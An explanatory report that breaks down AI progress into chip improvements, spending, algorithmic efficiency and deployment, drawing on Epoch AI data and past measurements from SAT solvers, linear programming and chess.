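# Hardware, algorithms and deployment as sources of AI progress, and what their record suggests for the near term

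## What counts as hardware, algorithmic and deployment progress?

Artificial intelligence systems have improved for three broad reasons, usually called hardware, algorithms and deployment. Hardware progress means that developers train and run systems on more computing power. Algorithmic progress means that researchers find better methods and better data, which get more out of the same computing power. Deployment progress means that companies and users make fuller use of existing models, by giving them tools, letting them work for longer or applying them to more things. The categories are broader than their names suggest, since writers often count money spent on chips as hardware and cleaner training data as algorithms.

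One argument about the next few years draws on all three kinds of progress and makes two claims. The first is that released systems lag behind what research has already shown to be possible, so the public will see some further improvement even if laboratories discover nothing new. The second is that computing keeps getting cheaper, so capabilities that now require a very large budget will come within reach of far more people. In *From AGI to ASI*, a long paper from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it highly plausible that the mental work today's models can do will become a cheap commodity, even without further breakthroughs at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add that falling training costs spread capabilities even when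 the leading developers keep their models to themselves. Testing the claim about lag requires comparing the date a laboratory first demonstrated a result with the date customers could buy it.

### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts these strengths, which are called parameters or weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. Developers first collect and filter an enormous body of text and other material. During pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, typically predicting the next fragment of text, while an algorithm corrects the weights after each error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

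Post-training is the further training after this first large pass. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, reward answers that human raters prefer, or reward solutions to maths and programming problems that a computer can check. Rewarding answers is called reinforcement learning, and it is one way to produce a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers can also get a good model more cheaply through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody has to build the larger model first.

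Inference means running the finished model. Training and inference are both measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to produce an answer. Reasoning models need extra operations for both.

Most people use AI models only through a harness (also called scaffolding), the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. Some developers sell access to the model and harness together. Others publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them.

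### Three delays

An idea can take a long time to become a product. An industry researcher interviewed for *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017) gave the example of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to correct each weight in a network with many layers. Researchers understood it decades before they had computers fast enough to train useful networks with it. The interviewee thought hardware and data explained almost all progress in the field. The example doesn't establish that, but it does show that an idea may not become a product until computing gets cheaper.

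The delay between training a model and releasing it is usually much shorter and has other causes, including further post-training, safety testing and the cost of serving customers. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Bengio and colleagues still described it as unreleased in their February 2026 report. Companies also use some models only internally, so outsiders cannot easily measure this delay.

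AI systems also take time to come into wide use after release. By the time of the same report, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. The share was over half the population in some countries but probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, a gap too large to be explained by the models themselves.

Deployment progress includes shortening the delays after training and getting more out of a model whose weights no longer change. Capability overhang is ability that existing models or hardware could already provide but that nobody yet uses. *When will language models be good enough?* gives a possible example: many users report that recent open-weight models with a good harness, running on modest consumer machines, are nearly as useful for programming as the best closed models of late 2025. These reports are not controlled comparisons, but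 if they hold up, they support both parts of the argument, because a better harness draws out unused ability and a cheap machine widens access.

### Better chips, or more money for chips

Developers rarely disclose how much compute a training run used, so researchers estimate it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the simplest method, which is to multiply training time, number of processor cores, peak speed and utilisation. Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a large public database of models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%.

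Epoch AI's worked example of estimating training compute from chip time is iGPT-L, an image model from 2020 that took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. A V100 can perform up to 125 trillion operations a second, so at an assumed 30% utilisation the total is about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A second method works for models whose design is public. For the usual kind of language model, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments processed. Epoch AI prefers this method where possible because it needs no guess about utilisation. For GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, Epoch AI had only second-hand reports, and it rates such database entries as uncertain by a factor of about 31 in either direction.

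Total compute can grow because chips improve or because someone spends more on them, and people call both "hardware progress". Hardware price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of chips buys, separates the two. A chip that runs twice as fast but costs twice as much is no improvement by this measure. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use price-performance to convert an investment of *i* dollars into a compute budget, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithmic efficiency to convert that budget into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Better chips change *f*ₕ, whereas spending more raises *i* and leaves *f*ₕ unchanged.

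### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic progress, which some authors call software progress, is any change in method or data that lets a model reach the same score with less training compute. Its unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the improvement. If a new method has a gain of 3, a developer who adopts it needs a third of the compute for the same result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain, which gives the amount that a developer with the old methods would have needed.

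*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain more carefully, as a function *f*(*C*) such that training the new way with *C*/*f*(*C*) operations matches training the old way with *C*. One number describes the improvement at every size only if *f* is constant. If *f* changes with *C*, the gain is scale-dependent and has to be quoted with the amount of compute.

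Algorithmic progress, as defined here, includes better data. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that "algorithmic" is therefore probably a misnomer, because better data may account for most of the gains. The definition also leaves out improvements that can't sensibly be expressed as a saving in compute. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists several, including training on human preferences, the ability to handle images as well as text, and tools. For example, more training on text prediction would not have given a 2019 model access to a web browser.

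With these terms the accounting identity for a single training run is:

effective compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × training time × algorithmic efficiency

These factors are easy to double-count. Byrnes imagines a company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% after it buys more chips, because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. They may well report this as a 1.5× algorithmic improvement, which it is from their perspective. But an analyst who counts all the extra chips and also multiplies by 1.5 credits the company with compute it never had. The same double-counting can happen when a new chip supports less precise arithmetic and programmers adapt the training method to use it.

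Effective compute is also an input, not a measure of capability. The essay *On AI and Compute* used a cruder equation, capability = compute × algorithms, in which doubling the input doubles capability. Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in effective compute might bring exponential growth in capability, linear growth, or something in between.

### From growth rates to shares

Suppose that training compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, so that effective compute grows 12×. (These are round numbers for illustration. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives about 5× a year for the training compute of frontier language models.) How much of the 12× growth is due to compute?

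Logarithms can divide the growth between compute and algorithms because they turn multiplication into addition. Compute's 4× growth is 2 doublings, algorithms' 3× is about 1.58, and the combined 12× is about 3.58. Compute therefore supplies 2/3.58, or 56%, and algorithms the other 44%. Subtraction doesn't work because, from a starting level of 1, compute alone would have added 3 units and algorithms alone 2, but together they add 11, which leaves 6 that can't be assigned to either one. Epoch AI uses the logarithmic rule to break down the growth of training compute itself, dividing the logarithm of each factor's growth rate by the sum of the logarithms for all factors.

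A share of 44% for algorithmic progress means that 44% of the doublings came from it, not that models would be 44% worse without it. Even this interpretation holds only if each factor would have grown as it did, with the same effect, without the other. That is doubtful, partly because algorithmic improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, they predicted a gain of 21.7×, but a model with all of them together gained only 7.9×.

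Credit is harder to divide when the benefit of a new method depends on compute. Suppose, as an invented example, that a method does nothing at the old scale but gives a 3× gain once compute has grown fourfold. If compute is added first, the split is 56% for compute and 44% for the method, as before. If the method is added first, compute gets 100%, even though the history is the same. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) faced a related problem in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, because they could not read shares directly off their statistical model's coefficients. They used Shapley values, a tool from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the invented example, this gives algorithms 22%. That is a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if compute stopped growing, in which case the next such method would yield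 nothing. Ho and colleagues also warn that developers have historically introduced new methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate in the data however one divides the credit.

### A better frontier, or a cheaper copy

A developer can use any gain in efficiency to get a better model for the same money or the same model for less. Pilz and colleagues call these the performance effect and the access effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise measures algorithmic progress both ways, as rising capability for a fixed compute budget and as falling compute for a fixed capability. The access effect can be very large. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

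The shares differ between the two, and it takes only one set of growth rates to see it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar improves about 1.5× a year, that investment in hardware grows about 2.5×, and that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3×. At the frontier all three count. In the cost of repeating something already achieved, extra investment drops out, because a larger budget does not make a fixed result cheaper. The logarithm rule then gives:

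| Source | Growth per year | Share of growth in effective compute at the frontier | Share of the fall in the cost of a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips per dollar | 1.5× | 17% | 27% |
| More money for chips | 2.5× | 38% | none |
| Algorithms and data | 3× | 45% | 73% |
| All together | | 11.25× a year | 4.5× a year |

On the same figures, the claim that hardware drives most AI progress may be right about the frontier, if "hardware" includes spending, but wrong about access. Distillation widens this difference because it makes existing abilities cheaper but cannot directly create new ones at the frontier. "Cheaper" can refer to either training or running a model. The ImageNet figures are training costs, whereas most users care about running costs, and Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in running costs.

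Wider access also doesn't necessarily let followers catch up. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the same efficiency gains reach everyone, so the largest investors use them to move further ahead and keep discovering new capabilities first. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues instead that returns to extra compute diminish so strongly that even companies which scale up exponentially faster than others will end with little advantage. Pilz and colleagues accept that a lead shrinks wherever performance has a ceiling, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. The two papers disagree about how many useful tasks have such a ceiling.

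## How much of the growth in computing power comes from better chips?

Better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI models. Developers got the rest by using more chips and training for longer. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, whose main analysis covers models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. Where it could, Epoch recorded each model's peak chip speed, number of chips and training time. It then fitted a constant yearly growth rate to each factor.

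| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

The shares follow from the logarithm rule. Speed per chip grew by 0.50 doublings a year, the number of chips by 0.76 and training time by 0.61, so speed supplied 0.50 of 1.87 doublings, or 27%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

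Epoch AI found the ranges by drawing 500 random samples of models from its own data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the trends to each. Each range covers the middle 80% of the results. Speed per chip would account for only 35% of the growth even if it were at the top of its range and the other two factors were at the bottom, and for 21% in the opposite case.

The three growth rates multiply to 3.65× a year, noticeably less than the direct estimate of 4.17×. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. It may know the chips used for one model and the training time of another, so each trend is based on a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product of the three grew 4.27× a year, and the difference from the direct estimate is not statistically significant.

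The calculation also leaves out utilisation, which Epoch AI could estimate for only 22 models. Among them it rose about 1.1× a year, which would make it 7% of the growth, but the range includes no growth. The choice of models and years matters a little more. Counting only the models that ranked in the top five raises the share of growth that comes from the number of chips from 40% to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in speed per chip to 1.6× a year, which would lift its share to about a third if the other factors stayed the same.

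None of these checks helps with the newest models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that there is little data on the training of closed frontier models after early 2025. The decomposition therefore mostly describes earlier years.

### What makes a chip faster

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the most important recent advances are higher transistor density, better chip architecture and less precise arithmetic. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip. When manufacturers fit more of them into the same area, designers can add more units that do arithmetic in parallel. Architecture is how designers use that area. An ordinary processor has to handle many kinds of programs, whereas an AI chip can devote much more space to specialised units that multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the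 computation in a neural network.

Precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, that a chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, and halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and even 4-bit ones, because neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding. But this is a one-off gain. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes a chip about four times as fast, which averages 15% a year if it takes a decade. Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

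Higher memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory) and faster links between chips raise utilisation rather than peak speed, because chips spend less time waiting. Chip designers now spend heavily on memory, which made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The speed of newly released chips has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015. The decomposition's lower figure of 1.41× is for the chips that developers used in very large training runs from 2018 on, and those runs can use fairly old hardware. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

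### Faster chips also cost more

Some of the extra speed comes from building bigger and more expensive chips. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100). The H100 still did 17 times as much computation per dollar, an improvement of about 1.6× a year, but comparing these two chips overstates the usual rate. Since the early 2010s, computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or grown by 1.32× a year. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, continues this pattern, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 overview. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts the rate at 1.35× a year, with a range of 1.25× to 1.47×.

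These rates are lower than the 1.5× a year that Genewein and colleagues use. If we replace their rate with 1.35× and keep their other two growth rates, better chips supply 13% rather than 17% of the growth in effective compute at the frontier, and 21% rather than 27% of the fall in the cost of a fixed capability. The order of the three sources stays the same.

Price-performance gives another way to divide the growth in training compute. If compute grows 4.17× a year and chips improve 1.35× per dollar, the cost of the largest training runs must grow about 3.1× a year. Better chips then account for 21% of the growth and higher spending for the rest. (Longer training counts as spending here, because a developer has to pay for the extra chip time.) This fits Epoch AI's finding that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending.

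The estimate for leading AI supercomputers is similar. Epoch AI collected data on more than 500 of them and found that their computing performance grew 2.5× a year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost and power needs both doubled each year. That leaves 1.25× a year for better chips, or 24% of the growth. The agreement is a bit weaker as evidence than it looks, because all these estimates come from one organisation and probably share some data.

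Better chips don't always lower prices for buyers. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. There is good evidence that computing gets cheaper over a decade, but a shortage can reverse that trend for a year or more.

### Running a model needs more than arithmetic

Peak speed is a reasonable guide to training, in which chips process large amounts of text in parallel. It is a worse guide to inference, in which a model writes its answer one token (a short fragment of text) at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights and stored results from earlier in the conversation, and fetching these from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic.

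Serving many users at once is more efficient, because the chips can fetch the model's weights once and use them for everybody. But each user's conversation needs its own space in memory, so memory limits how many users a chip can serve. A large model also has to be spread over several chips, which then wait for one another's results. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) therefore models the cost and speed of inference using memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency (the delay in moving data) as well as arithmetic.

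The usual unit for comparing chips, the H100-equivalent, leaves out all of this. It is the amount of hardware that matches one Nvidia H100 in peak speed, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* measures in 8-bit operations per second. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6× in a year, while its peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×.

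A Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6× in a year, with a 90% range of 4.2× to 5.1×. The calculation compares all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. It uses a standard task in which each request has 262,000 tokens of context already stored in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. On this task, one GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, has eight times the capacity of an H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory, though its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller. The Blackwell family supplied about 73% of the world's estimated capacity for running agents but only 50% of its peak computing power.

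Both growth figures count the same chips, so extra sales cannot explain the gap between them. That gap, a factor of about 1.8 (4.6 divided by 2.6), must come from chips better suited to inference. By the logarithm rule, it accounts for 37% of the growth in inference capacity, before counting any gain in peak speed per chip. Better chips have therefore contributed more to running models, at least in this one year, than the training decomposition would suggest.

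That conclusion depends on a calculation of what the hardware could do. The index leaves out software quality and the efficiency of particular models, and when Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate is unaffected if older chips also fall short by half, but 4.6× is too high if the newest chips fall further short than older ones, perhaps because programmers have had less time to adapt to them.

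NVIDIA reports an even larger improvement on a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis that replays recorded programming tasks. NVIDIA's GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, which the company attributes partly to fast links among 72 chips and partly to 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The result supports the view that links and number formats matter a great deal for this work, but it can't confirm a figure of 8× per chip, because it is a manufacturer's best result and is measured per unit of power.

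The jump from the H200 to Blackwell was also unusually large. On the same index, the step from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, is only about 2.2×. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the agent capacity of those sold a year earlier, already less than 4.6×. The price users pay for a model depends on this capacity, demand and the model itself.

### How fast the supply is growing

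Growth rates for AI computing are easy to confuse because they cover different quantities and periods. All the rates below are from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Total available computing capacity | since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× (doubling every seven months) |
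| OpenAI's computing capacity | 2023–2025 | about 4× |

The first row is the October 2026 estimate for new capacity. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew roughly 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and then grew 2.5× a year. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of the Rubin chips begin to count.

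The second row is an older estimate by Epoch AI, and its period includes the 2023 surge. The sales table behind it lists only Nvidia and Google chips before 2024, then adds AMD, Amazon and Huawei, which together make up about 25% of the computing power listed for the first quarter of 2024. Adding them partway through may make growth look faster than it was. So the drop from 3.3× to 2.5× does not show that growth in the supply of computing has recently slowed by that much.

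Higher spending also accounts for most of this growth. The large cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Nvidia's AI sales have grown at about the same rate since their jump in 2023. If total spending on chips grows 1.7× a year and the computing power sold grows 2.5×, each dollar buys about 1.47 times as much computing power each year as the year before. That is faster than the long-run trend and close to Genewein and colleagues' figure.

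The apparent acceleration in computing power per dollar could be real, but it could also come from a change in who makes the chips. Epoch AI's sales table puts a Google TPU v6e at about $4,000 and an Nvidia H100 at $25,000, although the Google chip has 93% of the H100's peak speed. Google designs the chip for itself, so the lower figure is presumably closer to a production cost than a market price. As Google's chips make up a larger share of the total, average computing power per dollar rises even if no company's engineering improves.

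Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. More powerful chips therefore accounted for about 28% of that quarter's growth, almost the same share as in the training decomposition.

Individual sites have grown faster than quarterly sales. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre was xAI's Colossus 1, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. By late May 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of about 760,000. Colossus 2 has since overtaken it, with a planned capacity of 1.1 million. A very large training run is easier to organise on one site than across several, so the growth of individual sites matters for the frontier even when the world's total supply grows more slowly.

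The leading laboratories have also taken a larger share of the supply. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using assumptions about which chips OpenAI had. Power tripled each year while computing capacity grew about fourfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. On these estimates, better chips supplied 21% of OpenAI's growth in computing capacity.

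OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. At the end of 2025, these two companies and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power, so their use could grow faster than the total supply for a while.

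### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Longer training runs accounted for a third of the growth in training compute, but training time has a limit that the other two factors don't share. A developer who wants a model ready by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and methods, and waiting is the better choice once a run would exceed a certain length.

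Suppose that chips and methods together improve by a constant factor *G* each year, and that a developer can't change either once training has begun. For a training run of *T* years that ends on a fixed date, effective compute is then proportional to *T* × *G*⁻ᵀ. A longer run allows more time for computation (*T*) but has to start with older technology (*G*⁻ᵀ). Effective compute is greatest when the run lasts 1/ln *G* years.

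Epoch AI uses growth rates of 1.35× a year for chips and 3× a year for algorithms, so *G* is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. An 18-month run that finished on the same day would have about 30% less effective compute, even though it would use chips worth the same amount for more than twice as long.

Epoch AI's range for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and most of the uncertainty comes from algorithms. The formula gives about 12 months if algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, and less than six months if it grows 6× a year. Growing budgets would shorten the best run length further if a developer had to choose all its chips at the start. Epoch AI leaves this effect out because it thinks engineers can add new chips partway through a run. If they can also bring in new methods during the run, the penalty for starting early is smaller and the limit is less strict.

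Training time grew about 1.4× a year among 38 language models released since 2020, each one of the five largest when it came out. At that rate, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, but the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached it already.

If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from about 4.2× a year to 2.7×. Developers could avoid the slowdown by increasing the number of chips 2.6× a year instead of 1.69×, which would cost much more. If they didn't, the share of growth due to better chips would rise from 27% to 40%, even though chips would be improving no faster than before.

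## What did hardware and algorithms contribute in earlier fields of computing?

In several older fields of computing, researchers can measure the contributions of hardware and algorithms separately by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines. This is impractical for the largest AI models because it would mean training an outdated design on a modern budget. Tests on logic solvers, planning software and chess programs mostly suggest that algorithms contributed between a third and two-thirds of the progress. Early work on image recognition gave similar answers, though it relied more on statistical analysis and less on swapping machines.

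### Logic solvers on old and new computers

The cleanest experiment concerns Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon machine from 2019. They tested each solver on 200 formulas, with a limit of 15 minutes for each formula.

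| Average number of formulas solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone adds 27 solved formulas and new software alone adds 41, but the two together add 138. So about half of the improvement appears only when a new solver runs on a new machine. Averaging over both orders of introducing them, as Shapley values do, gives software 55% of the credit and hardware 45%. If we instead count the formulas that at least one solver in a group could solve, hardware and software tie, with 124 each for old solvers on the new computer and new solvers on the old one.

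Part of the joint gain probably comes from the scoring. A formula counts only if the solver finishes within 15 minutes, and the set has many moderately difficult formulas. One speed-up might cut the solving time for such a formula from an hour to 20 minutes, and only a second would bring it under the limit. This can happen even if the two speed-ups simply multiply.

But solvers also differ widely in how much they gain from a new computer. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old computer and only 76 on the new one. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved just 77 on the old computer, the fewest of the three recent solvers, but 195 on the new one, the most of any solver. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation but suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

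The set-up probably understates what hardware contributed. Fichte and colleagues tested only solvers that do one thing at a time, which leaves out modern chips' ability to work in parallel. They also limited memory to what a computer of about 2002 would have had, and avoided recent formulas too large for the old machine.

The rate of progress also depends on how difficult the problems are. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared the best times for randomly generated formulas in the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. On one of her two measures, types of formula that had taken more than 100 seconds took 12% as long two years later, whereas types that had taken less than a second became 57% slower. Her other measure showed no such pattern. She estimated overall progress in the competitions at 5–15% a year. Progress looks much faster on formulas that an expert picked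 afterwards to illustrate it. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996.

### Linear programming

Linear programming finds the best value of a quantity, such as the lowest cost of a production plan, when all the constraints are linear. In the mixed-integer version, some variables must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Companies have paid for good solvers since the 1980s, so we can compare a long series of commercial releases.

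Bixby (2002), in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, reviewed the progress of linear programming solvers since 1987. Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, quote his conclusion that machines and algorithms had each become about a thousand times faster. Together, these gains would cut a year of computing to about 30 seconds. Koch and colleagues then measured progress over the next two decades by running old and new solvers on old and new machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, summarise the results as speedups of about 20 times from computers, 9 times from algorithms for ordinary linear programs and 50 times from algorithms for mixed-integer programs.

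| Type of problem | Period | Faster machines | Better algorithms | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1987–2001 | 1,000× | 1,000× | 50% |
| Linear | 2001–2020 | 20× | 9× | 42% |
| Mixed-integer | 2001–2020 | 20× | 50× | 57% |
| Mixed-integer | 21 years of releases | 1,500× | about 700,000× | 65% |

The shares follow from the logarithm rule. The last row comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which reanalysed a later benchmark by Bixby with nearly 1,900 real-world problems. On fixed hardware, the software doubled in speed every 13 months, which compounds to roughly 700,000× over 21 years. The 1,500× for machines is the gain implied by Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and was not measured.

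Mixed-integer programming is the most favourable case for algorithms, and there are reasons to discount it. Bixby ran Gurobi, a company that sells one of the solvers, so he had an incentive to show large gains. Hernandez and Brown know of no related field with faster measured progress over the period, and Grace points out that people noticed mixed-integer programming partly because it had improved so much. On the other hand, the benchmark stopped every solver after 30,000 seconds, which makes the old solvers look faster than they were and so understates the gains.

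Software for linear programs also improved more on larger problems. Between 1997 and 2001, it became 2.3 times as fast on average across 677 models, but more than 20 times as fast on models with over 500,000 constraints. The gains were uneven over time. According to figures from Bixby that Grace reproduces, algorithms for one type of linear program had become 3,300 times faster by 2004 and then improved little until 2011.

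### Chess

The contributions of hardware and algorithms are harder to separate in chess, although it has the longest record. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means roughly a 65% chance of winning. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) analyzed 31 programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, and they attributed the remaining 12% to factors such as better algorithms.

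Thompson and colleagues compared different programs, and the later ones had better algorithms as well as faster machines. Computing power is the only explanatory variable in their regression, so the regression also attributes to it any software improvements that arrived at the same time. The 88% therefore doesn't measure hardware's share of progress in the way the solver experiments do.

Tests that run the same software on different hardware mostly show a smaller effect. A gain of 242 points for a tenfold increase is 73 points per doubling, but the comparisons of modern engines in Grace's review suggest 30–60. Diminishing returns explain some of that gap. In the 1970s, when programs were weaker, versions of the program Belle gained about 200 points from searching one level deeper. That takes around six times the speed, so the gain was 77 points per doubling. The gains shrank once ratings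 passed 2,000.

Software also clearly mattered a lot. The best chess engine of 2013 rated 256 points above the best engine of 2006 when both used the same number of processors. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study that found a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, needed 480 specialised processors.

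Grace attributed about half of the progress in chess to hardware, though she called the estimates very noisy. A 2022 analysis by Tom Adamczewski, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, found that hardware was about twice as important as software. So algorithms probably contributed a third to a half of the progress.

In chess, the size of the problem is the number of moves a program looks ahead. A program that considers 10 moves at each turn has to examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. If a better method can safely ignore half the moves at each turn, the totals fall to 625 and 15,625, which is 16 times fewer positions at four moves and 64 times fewer at six. The same improvement is therefore worth more on a faster machine, which can search deeper.

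### Surveys across many fields

Grace's survey covered SAT, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms had generally been 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, which is between a third and a half of the total gain. She advised readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic, since people are more likely to measure and report on problems that are improving fast.

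In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) reduced this bias by starting from 57 textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list, and traced the improvements through more than 1,137 papers. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its number of steps grew more slowly with *n*, the size of the input.

The size of these speedups depends on *n*, the number of items. If an old algorithm needs *n*² steps and a new one needs *n* log₂ *n*, the new one is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. Sherry and Thompson compared the average yearly gain in each algorithm family with the growth in processor speed from 1978 to 2017.

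| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items. The median also hides enormous variation: nearly half of the families hardly improved at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone found a way to avoid an exponential number of steps. Compared with hardware, algorithms improved in large and infrequent jumps. (Grace found fairly smooth progress from year to year, but she mostly looked at programs and benchmarks that combine many small improvements.)

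Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithms have been particularly important in machine learning because its datasets are so large. That doesn't follow directly from their data, which cover only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. A neural network gives approximate answers, and there is no general formula for the number of training steps it needs to reach a given accuracy.

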